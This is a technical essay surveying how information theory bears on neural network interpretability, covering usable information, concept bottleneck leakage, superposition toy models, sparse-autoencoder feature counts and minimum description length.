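The argument applies to most of rate-distortion theory. Renumbering the entries of a codebook changes neither the rate nor the distortion, as long as the decoder uses the new numbers. Likewise, in the information bottleneck, if a readable description minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), so does every reversibly scrambled version of it.

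The conclusion is only that shortness doesn't make a code readable; a short code can still be easy to read. The second premise also assumes a limited reader, since someone with the key can read the encrypted message as well as the original. And the conclusion covers only measures that treat the code as a whole.

### Three properties in three bits

Take three yes-or-no properties of a passage of text: whether it is in French (x₁), whether it asks a question (x₂) and whether it mentions money (x₃). Suppose that they are independent and that each is true half the time. A direct code sends x₁, x₂ and x₃ as three binary digits. A mixed code sends

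a = x₁⊕x₂, b = x₂⊕x₃, c = x₁⊕x₂⊕x₃,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A French question that doesn't mention money is 110 in the direct code and 010 in the mixed one.

Both codes use 3 bits and neither loses anything, because the properties can be recovered from the mixed code as x₁ = b⊕c, x₂ = a⊕b⊕c and x₃ = a⊕c. But if you see only that a is 0, the passage is either a French question or neither French nor a question. These are equally likely, so the chance that it is in French is still one half. Similarly, no single digit of the mixed code carries any information about any single property.

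Mutual information can detect this difference if it is calculated for each digit separately. The information that each digit carries about its matching property adds up to 3 bits for the direct code and 0 for the mixed one. But calculating that sum requires first choosing which digits to read separately and which properties to ask about. If a, b and c were the properties of interest, the direct code would be the mixed one, since it would combine them by exclusive or in the same way. The probabilities don't make "in French" a more natural property than "either in French or a question, but not both", although English has a short phrase for the first and people find it useful.

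One possible reply is that an unreadable code only looks short because some of its length has been left out of the count. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case from logic that fits this reply. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom, written with a single connective ↑ meaning "not both", could replace the usual set of logical axioms. The system has a tiny vocabulary but is very hard to use. Ordinary statements get longer in it, as when "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and Queloz and Beckmann treat the saving as a false economy.

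The reply doesn't help with the mixed code, whose messages are exactly as long as those of the direct code. The mixed code only adds three formulas for unmixing it. A sender has to supply those once, so over a long series of messages they add almost no length per message.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, repair the measure by including the reader in it. They represent a reader as a set V of permitted prediction rules. A rule f takes what the reader sees, x, and returns a forecast f[x], which assigns a probability to each possible value of Y. It must also return a forecast when the reader sees nothing, written ∅. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best permitted rule:

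H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no single best rule.) H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, as in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021). Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be free to ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

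Suppose a reader can look at only one digit and wants to know whether the passage is in French. Before looking, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. With the direct code, the reader can copy the first digit and always be right, so no uncertainty remains and the usable information is 1 bit. With the mixed code, the two answers are still equally likely after the reader sees any one digit, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit and the usable information is 0.

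Here is the same calculation for all three properties and for some other readers:

| Reader | Direct code: French, question, money | Mixed code: French, question, money |
|---|---|---|
| Sees any one digit | 1, 1, 1 bits | 0, 0, 0 bits |
| Sees any two digits | 1, 1, 1 bits | 1, 0, 1 bits |
| Sees all three, can use any rule | 1, 1, 1 bits | 1, 1, 1 bits |
| Sees all three, can only use a weighted sum | 1, 1, 1 bits | 0, 0, 0 bits |

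The last reader sees the entire mixed code but can extract nothing from it, because a weighted sum of the digits can't compute an exclusive or. Researchers often use this kind of reader when they train a simple linear classifier on a network's activations to test what the activations represent.

Processing data can also increase its usable information, as when a program converts the mixed code back into the direct one. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. People can nevertheless predict the label much better after decryption. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still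 holds for it.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than I(X;T). The dispute about compression in neural networks continued partly because nobody could estimate I(X;T) reliably. To estimate usable information, a researcher trains the chosen type of reader with and without the input and compares the prediction errors. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitably simple readers, the error of the estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples.

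Computing the measure for single examples is also useful for oversight, because an average can hide rare failures. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single example can be negative, which means the reader would have predicted that example better by ignoring the input.

### The cost of choosing a reader

With this fix, a code no longer has a single score. The mixed code provides 0 or 3 bits, depending on who reads it. This is manageable for an automated monitor, because its designers can state what kind of classifier it is. But nobody can write down the set of prediction rules available to a person, so researchers have to use a trained classifier as a stand-in, and a powerful one may easily read a code that a person cannot.

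The choice of question matters as much as the choice of reader. If the one-digit reader has to determine whether exactly one of "French" and "question" is true, the mixed code provides 1 bit of information and the direct code provides none.

Once the reader and the questions are fixed, though, we can measure how much longer a code must be to be readable. In the French example, the readable code is no longer than the scrambled one, but sometimes it has to be. Suppose a photograph shows a robin, a sparrow, an owl or a penguin, each equally likely. Two binary digits are enough to identify the bird. If "robin" is 00, a reader who sees only one digit gains 0.31 bit about whether the bird is a robin, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.81 bit. To let that reader answer fully for every species, the code needs a separate digit for each one, or four in all. With 1,024 species, the compact code needs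 10 digits and the readable one needs 1,024.

Both codes for the four birds contain exactly 2 bits of information, so mutual information does not measure this drawback, which is the need for more digits or, in a network, more neurons.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These networks make predictions from a list of concepts that people have written in advance. Given a photograph of a bird, the network first scores each concept, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the species from the scores. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

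These models leak, meaning that their scores carry information beyond the named concepts. A score is usually a continuous number, so 4.1 and 4.3 might both mean "black wings" while the difference between them depends on the background of the photograph. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the design allows this. Training requires that each concept be recoverable from its score, but not that the score contain nothing else. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still meet this requirement. Because training also rewards accurate predictions, it favors keeping any extra information that improves them.

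To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict a missing property from the true concept values, and another to predict it from those values plus the model's scores. Leakage is how much adding the scores reduces uncertainty about the property, as a percentage of the property's entropy. This in effect measures how much usable information the scores give the classifiers.

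They address this by penalising I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that the score Zⱼ still carries about the image X once the true value of its concept Cⱼ is known. In practice, a small extra component predicts each score from Cⱼ, and training pushes the score towards that prediction. The penalty applies to each score separately, so it discourages mixtures like a, b and c. For a single yes-or-no concept, the only relabelling left is to swap "yes" and "no", which a reader could quickly work out.

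The following table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with those trained under the strongest penalty that Almudévar and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
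| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Accuracy collapsed on MPI3D and Shapes3D because of how the test was set up. The task was to name an object's shape, but the concept list covered other things, so a model that used only the listed concepts would have had little to go on. The near-perfect accuracy of the ordinary models was therefore a sign of heavy leakage, and an effective bottleneck should make that accuracy fall.

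With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. The listed concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%, so the scores must still have carried plenty of information about shape. The leakage measure did not detect this information because it tested only for floor colour and wall colour. This should worry an overseer, since a low leakage score is reassuring only about the properties tested.

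On the three sets of real photographs, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the models predicted the listed concepts about as well as before. But the penalty removed only part of the leakage, and hardly any on CIFAR-10. Removing all the leakage might lower accuracy further.

Removing information that the task did not need reduced accuracy much less. Ordinary models retained some of this information, and their scores reduced uncertainty about an irrelevant property by 7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. Even the weakest penalty brought both figures to zero, without any loss of accuracy on Shapes3D. In these tests, compression therefore made the scores cleaner, with little loss of accuracy as long as it removed only irrelevant detail.

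#### A penalty that improved accuracy

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used a broader penalty, on all the information the concept scores carry about the image. They calculated it in two ways and added each version to several existing types of concept bottleneck model. On CUB, both versions improved accuracy for every type, by between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points.

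Leakage on CUB also fell for every type of model measured when the models had the full concept list. The main measure of leakage, the Oracle Impurity Score, rises when a concept's score reveals more about the other concepts than its true value would. In one standard type of model, the impurity score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and some models lost about a percentage point of accuracy. On aPY, another set of photographs, the same standard type's accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network with no concept requirement.

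The two papers seem to disagree about whether removing leakage lowers accuracy, but their tests differed. Almudévar and colleagues withheld concepts, including 15 of the 27 groups of bird attributes in CUB, and raised the penalty until accuracy fell. With their mildest penalty, accuracy on CUB was 78.3%, slightly above the ordinary model's 77.6%. So a mild penalty may leave accuracy unchanged or even raise it, while a strict penalty lowers it when the concept list omits something the task needs. Requiring concepts still lowered accuracy in Galliamov and colleagues' tests, where their best model on CUB reached 77.8% and a network with no concept requirement reached 91.9%.

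Galliamov and colleagues expected the penalised models to carry less information about the image. This held for some types, but the plain concept bottleneck models carried less information than their penalised versions and still leaked more. They suggest that the plain models over-compress, discarding useful information along with the noise. If the estimates are right, the more compressed scores were less readable in this case. But mutual information is hard to measure in networks, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a firm counterexample to the idea that shorter codes are easier to read.

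### Colour words

The relabelling argument proves that efficient but unreadable codes exist, but not that training finds them. To conclude that real networks will be hard to read, a pessimist must also assume that nothing in training favours codes that suit a human reader. Optimists deny this, and some of their best evidence comes from human language.

In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky, working with Naftali Tishby and others, applied the information bottleneck to colour naming. A speaker has a colour in mind and compresses it into a word, from which a listener tries to recover the colour. More colour words allow more precision but require the words to carry more information. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the colour vocabularies of many languages with the best possible trade-off between the two, and found them close to it.

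This shows that a code people can read may also be highly efficient. An efficient code may still be unreadable, because replacing every colour word with a random number would leave the vocabulary just as efficient.

The result still gives the optimist some support, because swapping the words leaves the groups of colours intact, and the theory predicts those groups. An efficient vocabulary puts similar colours under one word because confusing them causes the listener only a small error. Zaslavsky and colleagues based their measure of error on human colour perception, so "similar" means similar to human eyes. When the distortion measure reflects what people care about, optimal compression may well produce categories that people recognise. Extending this to neural networks requires assuming that the errors a network learns to avoid are roughly the ones that matter to people.

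### Networks built to compress

Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues derive the network itself from a compression objective. Their coding rate estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of activation vectors within a given error, using the Gaussian formula from rate-distortion theory. They look for representations with a large rate reduction, which is the rate for all the vectors together minus the rate when each group of vectors has its own code. The reduction is large when each group is compact and the groups point in different directions.

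"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" describes transformers (the architecture behind current language models) in which each layer carries out a step of a procedure for improving this kind of objective. It presents them as readable by construction, because the derivation gives the purpose of every operation in the network. The original versions were somewhat worse at classifying images than standard transformers of similar size.

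Knowing the purpose of an operation helps, but it does not reveal what the learned activations stand for. The relabelling problem also applies here, because rotating all the activation vectors together leaves the coding rate unchanged. The rate depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. Rate reduction alone therefore gives no reason for the network's axes to line up with human concepts. The white-box transformers add a term that favours sparse activations, which singles out particular axes. Calling those axes readable still requires assuming that sparse directions tend to match properties people recognise.

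### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the optimists' general premise as a conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system's knowledge falls within some suitable class of complexity. The strong form replaces "most" with "all".

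The existence of what they call alien concepts could make the principle false. These are concepts that matter to a model's behaviour but can't be put into terms that any person could grasp. A model may also use many concepts that people don't yet have, but these are no obstacle if people can learn them with effort and a good explanation. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, attempts to explain it would fail.

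Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the weak form as a precondition for reverse-engineering networks, but they offer no argument that it is true. They also don't define the class of complexity or give a measure for "most". A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds that how to measure an explanation's simplicity is still an open question. Even the strong form allows people as much time as they need, along with notes and other aids, so the principle could be true even if the explanation of a particular model took years to work through.

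Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to connect the conjecture to code length. They separate the length of the description of a model's parts from the length of the description relating those parts to human concepts, and warn that a concise description is not necessarily easy to interpret. They then prove that shortening the description of the parts never lengthens the total, provided that whenever the code gives one version of the model a shorter description than another, that version is at least as easy to interpret. The proof is sound, but this condition builds readability into the code, so someone has to know which parts people find easy before choosing it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism.

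Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to doubt that training alone would meet such a condition. They argue that human understanding is compact partly because people have to remember it, display it to others to earn their trust, and teach it. Those pressures favour a few principles that can be stated aloud. Training a network for accurate prediction imposes none of them, so they expect it to lead to what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts well but is too complex to inspect. This is the premise the pessimist was missing. The philosophical argument is plausible, but they don't test it on any networks.

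### Comparing human and model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of category directly. The human data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and came from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The study compared these data with how more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, represent the same words.

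For each model, they sorted the word vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps points close to the centre of their cluster. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so a larger model did not always match better.

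The models did worse on the internal structure of the categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, and correlated this closeness with the human typicality ratings. In the input layers, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less closely than the input layers did, which suggests that the models trade gradations within a category for clear boundaries between categories.

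Finally, Shani and colleagues gave each set of categories a compression score. The score is the sum of the information that an item's category carries about the item and the average squared distance between the items' vectors and the centre of their category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They found no correlation between a model's compression score and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

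The compression result is weaker than it sounds, because the test favours the models. The distortion term measures distance in the models' own vector spaces, and k-means is designed to minimise that distance. Human categories would probably score worse on this test even if they were ideal for human purposes. The result also does not contradict the work on colour words, because the two studies measured error differently. Zaslavsky and colleagues found human categories nearly optimal by a human measure of error, whereas Shani and colleagues found them wasteful by a model's measure.

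The typicality result does not depend on the compression score, and it is the better evidence against the optimists. If models and people divided up the world in the same way, items that people consider typical of a category, such as robins for birds, should be closer to the category name in a model's representations. In most of these models the agreement is slight. But closeness to the category name is a very simple measure, and the representations may contain information about typicality that it can't detect. Explanatory optimism also requires only that people can learn the concepts a model uses, which a comparison with their existing categories does not test.

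## Superposition as lossy compression

Even if a network used only concepts that people recognise, its neurons could still be hard to interpret. As with the code for bird species, giving each concept its own place can take far more room than a compact code. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, and there may be far more features worth representing. Superposition lets the layer represent more of them but introduces some error.

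### Two features in one neuron

Suppose a layer has one neuron to represent two independent yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, each active with probability q. The neuron could store f₁ and ignore f₂. A decoder that always guesses "inactive" for f₂ would then be wrong with probability q.

Alternatively, the neuron could store both features in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. The decoder is also correct if only f₂ is active, or if neither is. If both are active, they cancel out and both estimates are 0, which is wrong. This happens with probability q² and produces two errors, so the expected number of errors is 2q².

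*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why rare features can share a neuron more easily. If each feature is active with probability q = 0.01, sharing the neuron instead of ignoring f₂ cuts the expected errors per input from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing produces fewer errors whenever q is below one half.

The shared code also loses almost no information. At q = 1%, the two features have a combined entropy of 0.1616 bits, and h retains 0.1601 bits. So superposition uses one fewer neuron here but hardly changes the number of bits.

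The saving depends on the decoder. A decoder that can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to do this kind of packing with more features. Each input is a list x of feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer neurons and tries to rebuild it:

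h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a vector of learned biases. The loss is the squared error in each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over features. Importance represents how much a feature would help with a real task.

To estimate feature i, the network measures how far h points along Wᵢ. If only feature j is active, with value 1, the result is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, although it ought to be zero. This error is called interference, and it is the distortion the network accepts in return for storing extra features. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

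Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing extra features by letting directions overlap never lowers the total loss, so the network keeps as many of the most important features as it has neurons and drops the rest.

The ReLU removes some interference. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap with another feature produces a negative estimate for that other feature, which the ReLU sets to zero, the correct value. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, but it also lowers the estimates of active features. When several features are active at once, their interference can add up and these corrections can fail. Sparsity helps by making such inputs rare.

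The trained networks with five features and two neurons behaved as this account predicts. When every feature was always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this arrangement have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so the network now needed negative biases.

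As sparsity or importance varied, features switched abruptly between having their own dimension, sharing one and being dropped. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change. They were cautious about how far their results apply to real networks.

### How much overlap can save

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on the benefit for a similar network. It has N neurons and M equally important features, each active with probability q. They removed the biases and replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They measured the benefit by how far the best network's loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero.

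Without overlap, the reduction is of order qN, and a linear network does no better. With the cube and more than N³ features, the reduction is at most of order qN³ and at least of order qN³ or Nq^(1/3), whichever is smaller. The two bounds match when q is below about 1/N³, and overlap then increases the reduction by a factor of order N², or about 100 for ten neurons, ignoring constants. For less sparse features the bounds differ, and simulations with 10 and 15 neurons did not determine where the true value lies.

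This confirms that sparsity and a nonlinear decoder can together make superposition very worthwhile. But the factor N² comes from the cube, and a fifth power would give N⁴, so it isn't a prediction for ReLU networks. If M is much larger than N³, most of the loss remains even with the best network.

Storing features is easier than computing with them. A layer can represent a number of rare features that grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that sets a lower limit for networks that compute logical ANDs of pairs of features. If a design of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any arrangement of ANDs in a certain family, the number of outputs is limited to growing slightly more slowly than the square of the number of neurons. A network specialised for one task may do better.

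Real language models show some evidence of superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies toy networks of different widths N. When a network represents only some of the features, most of the loss comes from those it drops. When it represents nearly all of them, the remaining loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/N, because the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/N. Open language models show a similar pattern, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison treats each token as a feature and examines only the part of the model that produces its final predictions. It doesn't establish what happens in the intermediate layers.

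### Dividing capacity among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which features should have to share. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of neurons.

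At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a dimension of its own if even the last small increase to full capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount. If even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less, the feature gets no capacity.

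They worked this out exactly for a network that approximates a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features share neurons depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare large values. If the kurtosis is 3 (the value for a Gaussian) or lower, no features share neurons. At a higher kurtosis k, a feature shares neurons if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ depends partly on the number of neurons. For example, features that are zero 99% of the time and Gaussian otherwise have a kurtosis of 300, so those that share neurons can differ in importance by a factor of about 150.

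This resembles reverse water-filling, with dimensions in place of bits. A feature that a layer drops entirely can't influence later computation through that layer. Features that matter just enough to keep are the difficult ones for an overseer, because they share dimensions with other features.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, is not proof of superposition. If two features each align with their own neuron and you rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and nothing has been compressed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons to this kind of change of coordinates. One of its examples is a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to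 both lipstick and wild boars.

Rotation seems to explain mixed neurons better in some parts of a network than in others. Elhage and colleagues note that applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately makes the neurons' axes special, which makes features more likely to line up with them. Word vectors have no such axes. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became mixed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, because random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

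### Counting effective features

In the toy model, researchers can calculate overlaps because they know the features. For networks whose features are unknown, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE):

1. Train an SAE on a layer's activations.
2. Add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share pᵢ.
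3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. Take F = exp(H(p)) as the number of effective features.
5. Divide by the number of neurons N to get the superposition measure ψ = F/N.

If five features have equal shares of the activation, H is ln 5 and F is 5, so ψ is 2.5 in a layer of two neurons. If one feature has 60% and the other four have 10% each, F falls to about 3.4 and ψ to 1.7. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ψ above 1 means the layer's compression is lossy.

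They tested the measure on 100 toy models, each squeezing 20 features into 5 neurons. The SAE-based values had a 0.94 correlation with reference values calculated from the models' weights. This shows that an SAE can recover the relative amount of superposition in a simple case, but not that F is the right number of neurons, since the correlation would be just as high if every count were doubled.

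#### Results in trained networks

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout encourages mixed neurons, which respond to several features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible, because copying a feature across several neurons preserves it when some are switched off, but leaves less room for other features. If so, neurons can become more mixed while superposition decreases.

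Small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences showed no superposition above ψ = 1. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, ψ rose to about 1, and further reductions made performance collapse. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features are not sparse enough to overlap safely.

In a network learning addition modulo 53, the effective feature count dropped sharply when the network began to get new examples right. This result comes from a single training run, but it fits the earlier finding that a network's complexity falls during grokking.

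In the language model Pythia-70M, the number of effective features peaked in an early layer, then fell before partly recovering. The peak layer has 512 outputs, and the paper's text reports 5,600 effective features for it, while a figure caption reports 10,000. ψ would therefore be about 11 or 20, respectively.

#### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, because an attacker can weakly activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up. In their toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition is the main cause of this vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

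Bereska and colleagues found that training small image classifiers to resist attacks sometimes reduced their number of effective features. The number fell by up to 60% with ten classes, but rose to as much as twice the original with only two. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it must reduce them. There were exceptions, including some two-class networks with fewer features than three-class ones.

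This is evidence against a universal link between robustness and reduced superposition, but its strength depends on how superposition is measured. Shi and colleagues report that Gorton and Lewis measured features per dimension from the weights of toy models and found that adversarial training reduced it. They also found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of image classifiers more accurately when the classifiers are more robust. Adversarial training may therefore change how well the SAE works, which could account for some of the change in F.

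### What F and ψ measure

The weakest step in the method is converting entropy into a number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues base it on Shannon's source-coding theorem, by which a long stream of independent symbols can be stored without loss in about H bits per symbol. The theorem doesn't determine how many neurons this takes, so the method adds the assumption that each effective feature has its own neuron. Five equally likely symbols, for example, have an entropy of 2.3 bits, and three neurons that each output 0 or 1 are enough to tell them apart.

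F is also not the minimum number of neurons needed to avoid interference, because interference depends on which features occur together, and the shares don't include that information. Five independent features with shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 3.4, but they need five neurons for their directions to be perpendicular. F can also be too high, as when two features are always active together with equal strength. F is then 2, although one neuron could store both without loss.

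ψ also does not measure distortion. In the example of two features in one neuron, if the SAE finds both features, their shares are equal and ψ is 2 for every value of q. But the expected number of errors per input is 2q², which falls from 0.32 at q = 0.4 to 0.0002 at q = 0.01.

A lossless limit for neurons is also hard to define, because a neuron's output is a real number, and with unlimited precision its digits could store any number of yes-or-no features. Shi and colleagues explain that the capacity in bits is finite only when precision or noise is specified. If outputs run from −1 to 1 and values must differ by at least 0.01 to be distinguishable, each neuron has 201 possible values, or about 7.7 bits. One neuron could then represent all 32 combinations of five yes-or-no features, but a simple decoder could not recover the individual features, so the practical limit depends on the decoder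 as well as the number of neurons.

Finally, errors in the SAE carry over to F. An SAE can split one feature into several latents or miss a feature. In one test with a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the researchers enlarged the SAE, although it levelled off with a stronger penalty. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count. On that reading, ψ is a useful index of how widely a layer spreads its activation over latents, but it is not a rate in bits or a point on a rate-distortion curve.

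### Reading directions instead of neurons

A limit on the number of neurons can explain why mixed neurons exist. The network can still be interpreted, because a reader doesn't have to interpret each neuron separately. Someone who knows that a positive value of h means f₁ and a negative value means f₂ can read the shared neuron almost perfectly when the features are rare.

The number of neurons a layer needs therefore depends on how its features are read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares two methods for reading a layer that stores M features, of which at most k are active at once. The first reads each feature using only a weighted sum of neurons. The second uses a more elaborate algorithm to search for the combination of features that fits the activations with the smallest total strength. The table adds a third method, which requires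 a separate neuron for every feature.

| Reader | Neurons needed, ignoring constant factors | One million features, 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | M | 1,000,000 |
| Weighted sum per feature | Between (k²/log k) × log(M/k) and k² log M | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| Search algorithm | k log(M/k) | 200 |

The figures in the last column use natural logarithms and set the unknown constants to 1, so only large differences between them are meaningful. By these estimates, a developer who insisted on one feature per neuron would have to widen the layer enormously or let it drop most of its features, which would hurt the model's performance. Allowing the reader to use weighted sums avoids most of this widening or loss of features.

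The formulas for weighted sums guarantee a small error for every possible combination of k active features. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about k log M neurons are enough if the readings only have to be accurate with high probability on any given input. An overseer worried about rare failures may want the stronger guarantee, which requires more neurons.

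Reading by weighted sums also requires knowing the weights. For a million features in a layer of 5,500 neurons, the full list would contain 5.5 billion numbers. This list serves as a codebook, whose size rate-distortion theory doesn't count in the rate. Nobody knows these weights in advance for a trained network, so researchers estimate them, usually with an SAE. Shi and colleagues stress that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the directions the network uses.

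## Measuring the length of an explanation in bits

Minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, counts the bits needed to describe the codebook, which rate-distortion theory leaves out of the rate. In this framework, a hypothetical sender transmits an explanation of some data, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. The best explanation is the one that minimizes the total number of bits sent.

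Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips, of which 100 came up heads. Sending the flips one by one takes 1,000 bits. The sender could instead state the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then send the flips in a code designed for a coin that lands heads a tenth of the time, which takes about 469 more. An explanation that listed every flip would leave nothing else to send, but the list would take 1,000 bits.

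### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. For each of a network's activation vectors, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder once, and the receiver uses it to rebuild every vector to within an agreed error. Among the SAEs that meet this limit, Ayonrinde et al. prefer the one with the shortest description.

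Sender and receiver agree in advance on the precision of the numbers and, in the more exact version of the calculation, on how often each latent takes each value. The receiver doesn't need the encoder or the meanings of the latents, because a program can rebuild the vectors without being told, for example, that one latent responds to French. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that a full explanation would also describe the latents in words, but they don't count the bits for those descriptions.

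They also leave the decoder out of the total, much as rate-distortion theory leaves out the codebook. For an SAE with 25,000 latents and activation vectors of 768 numbers, the decoder contains 19.2 million numbers. Storing them at 8 bits each adds 0.15 bits per vector when spread over a billion vectors, but 1,536 bits per vector when spread over 100,000. A person studying a network will look at far fewer than 100,000 examples, so the decoder would add even more bits per example.

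### Why the number of active latents is not a rate

If k latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the description takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ D) bits.

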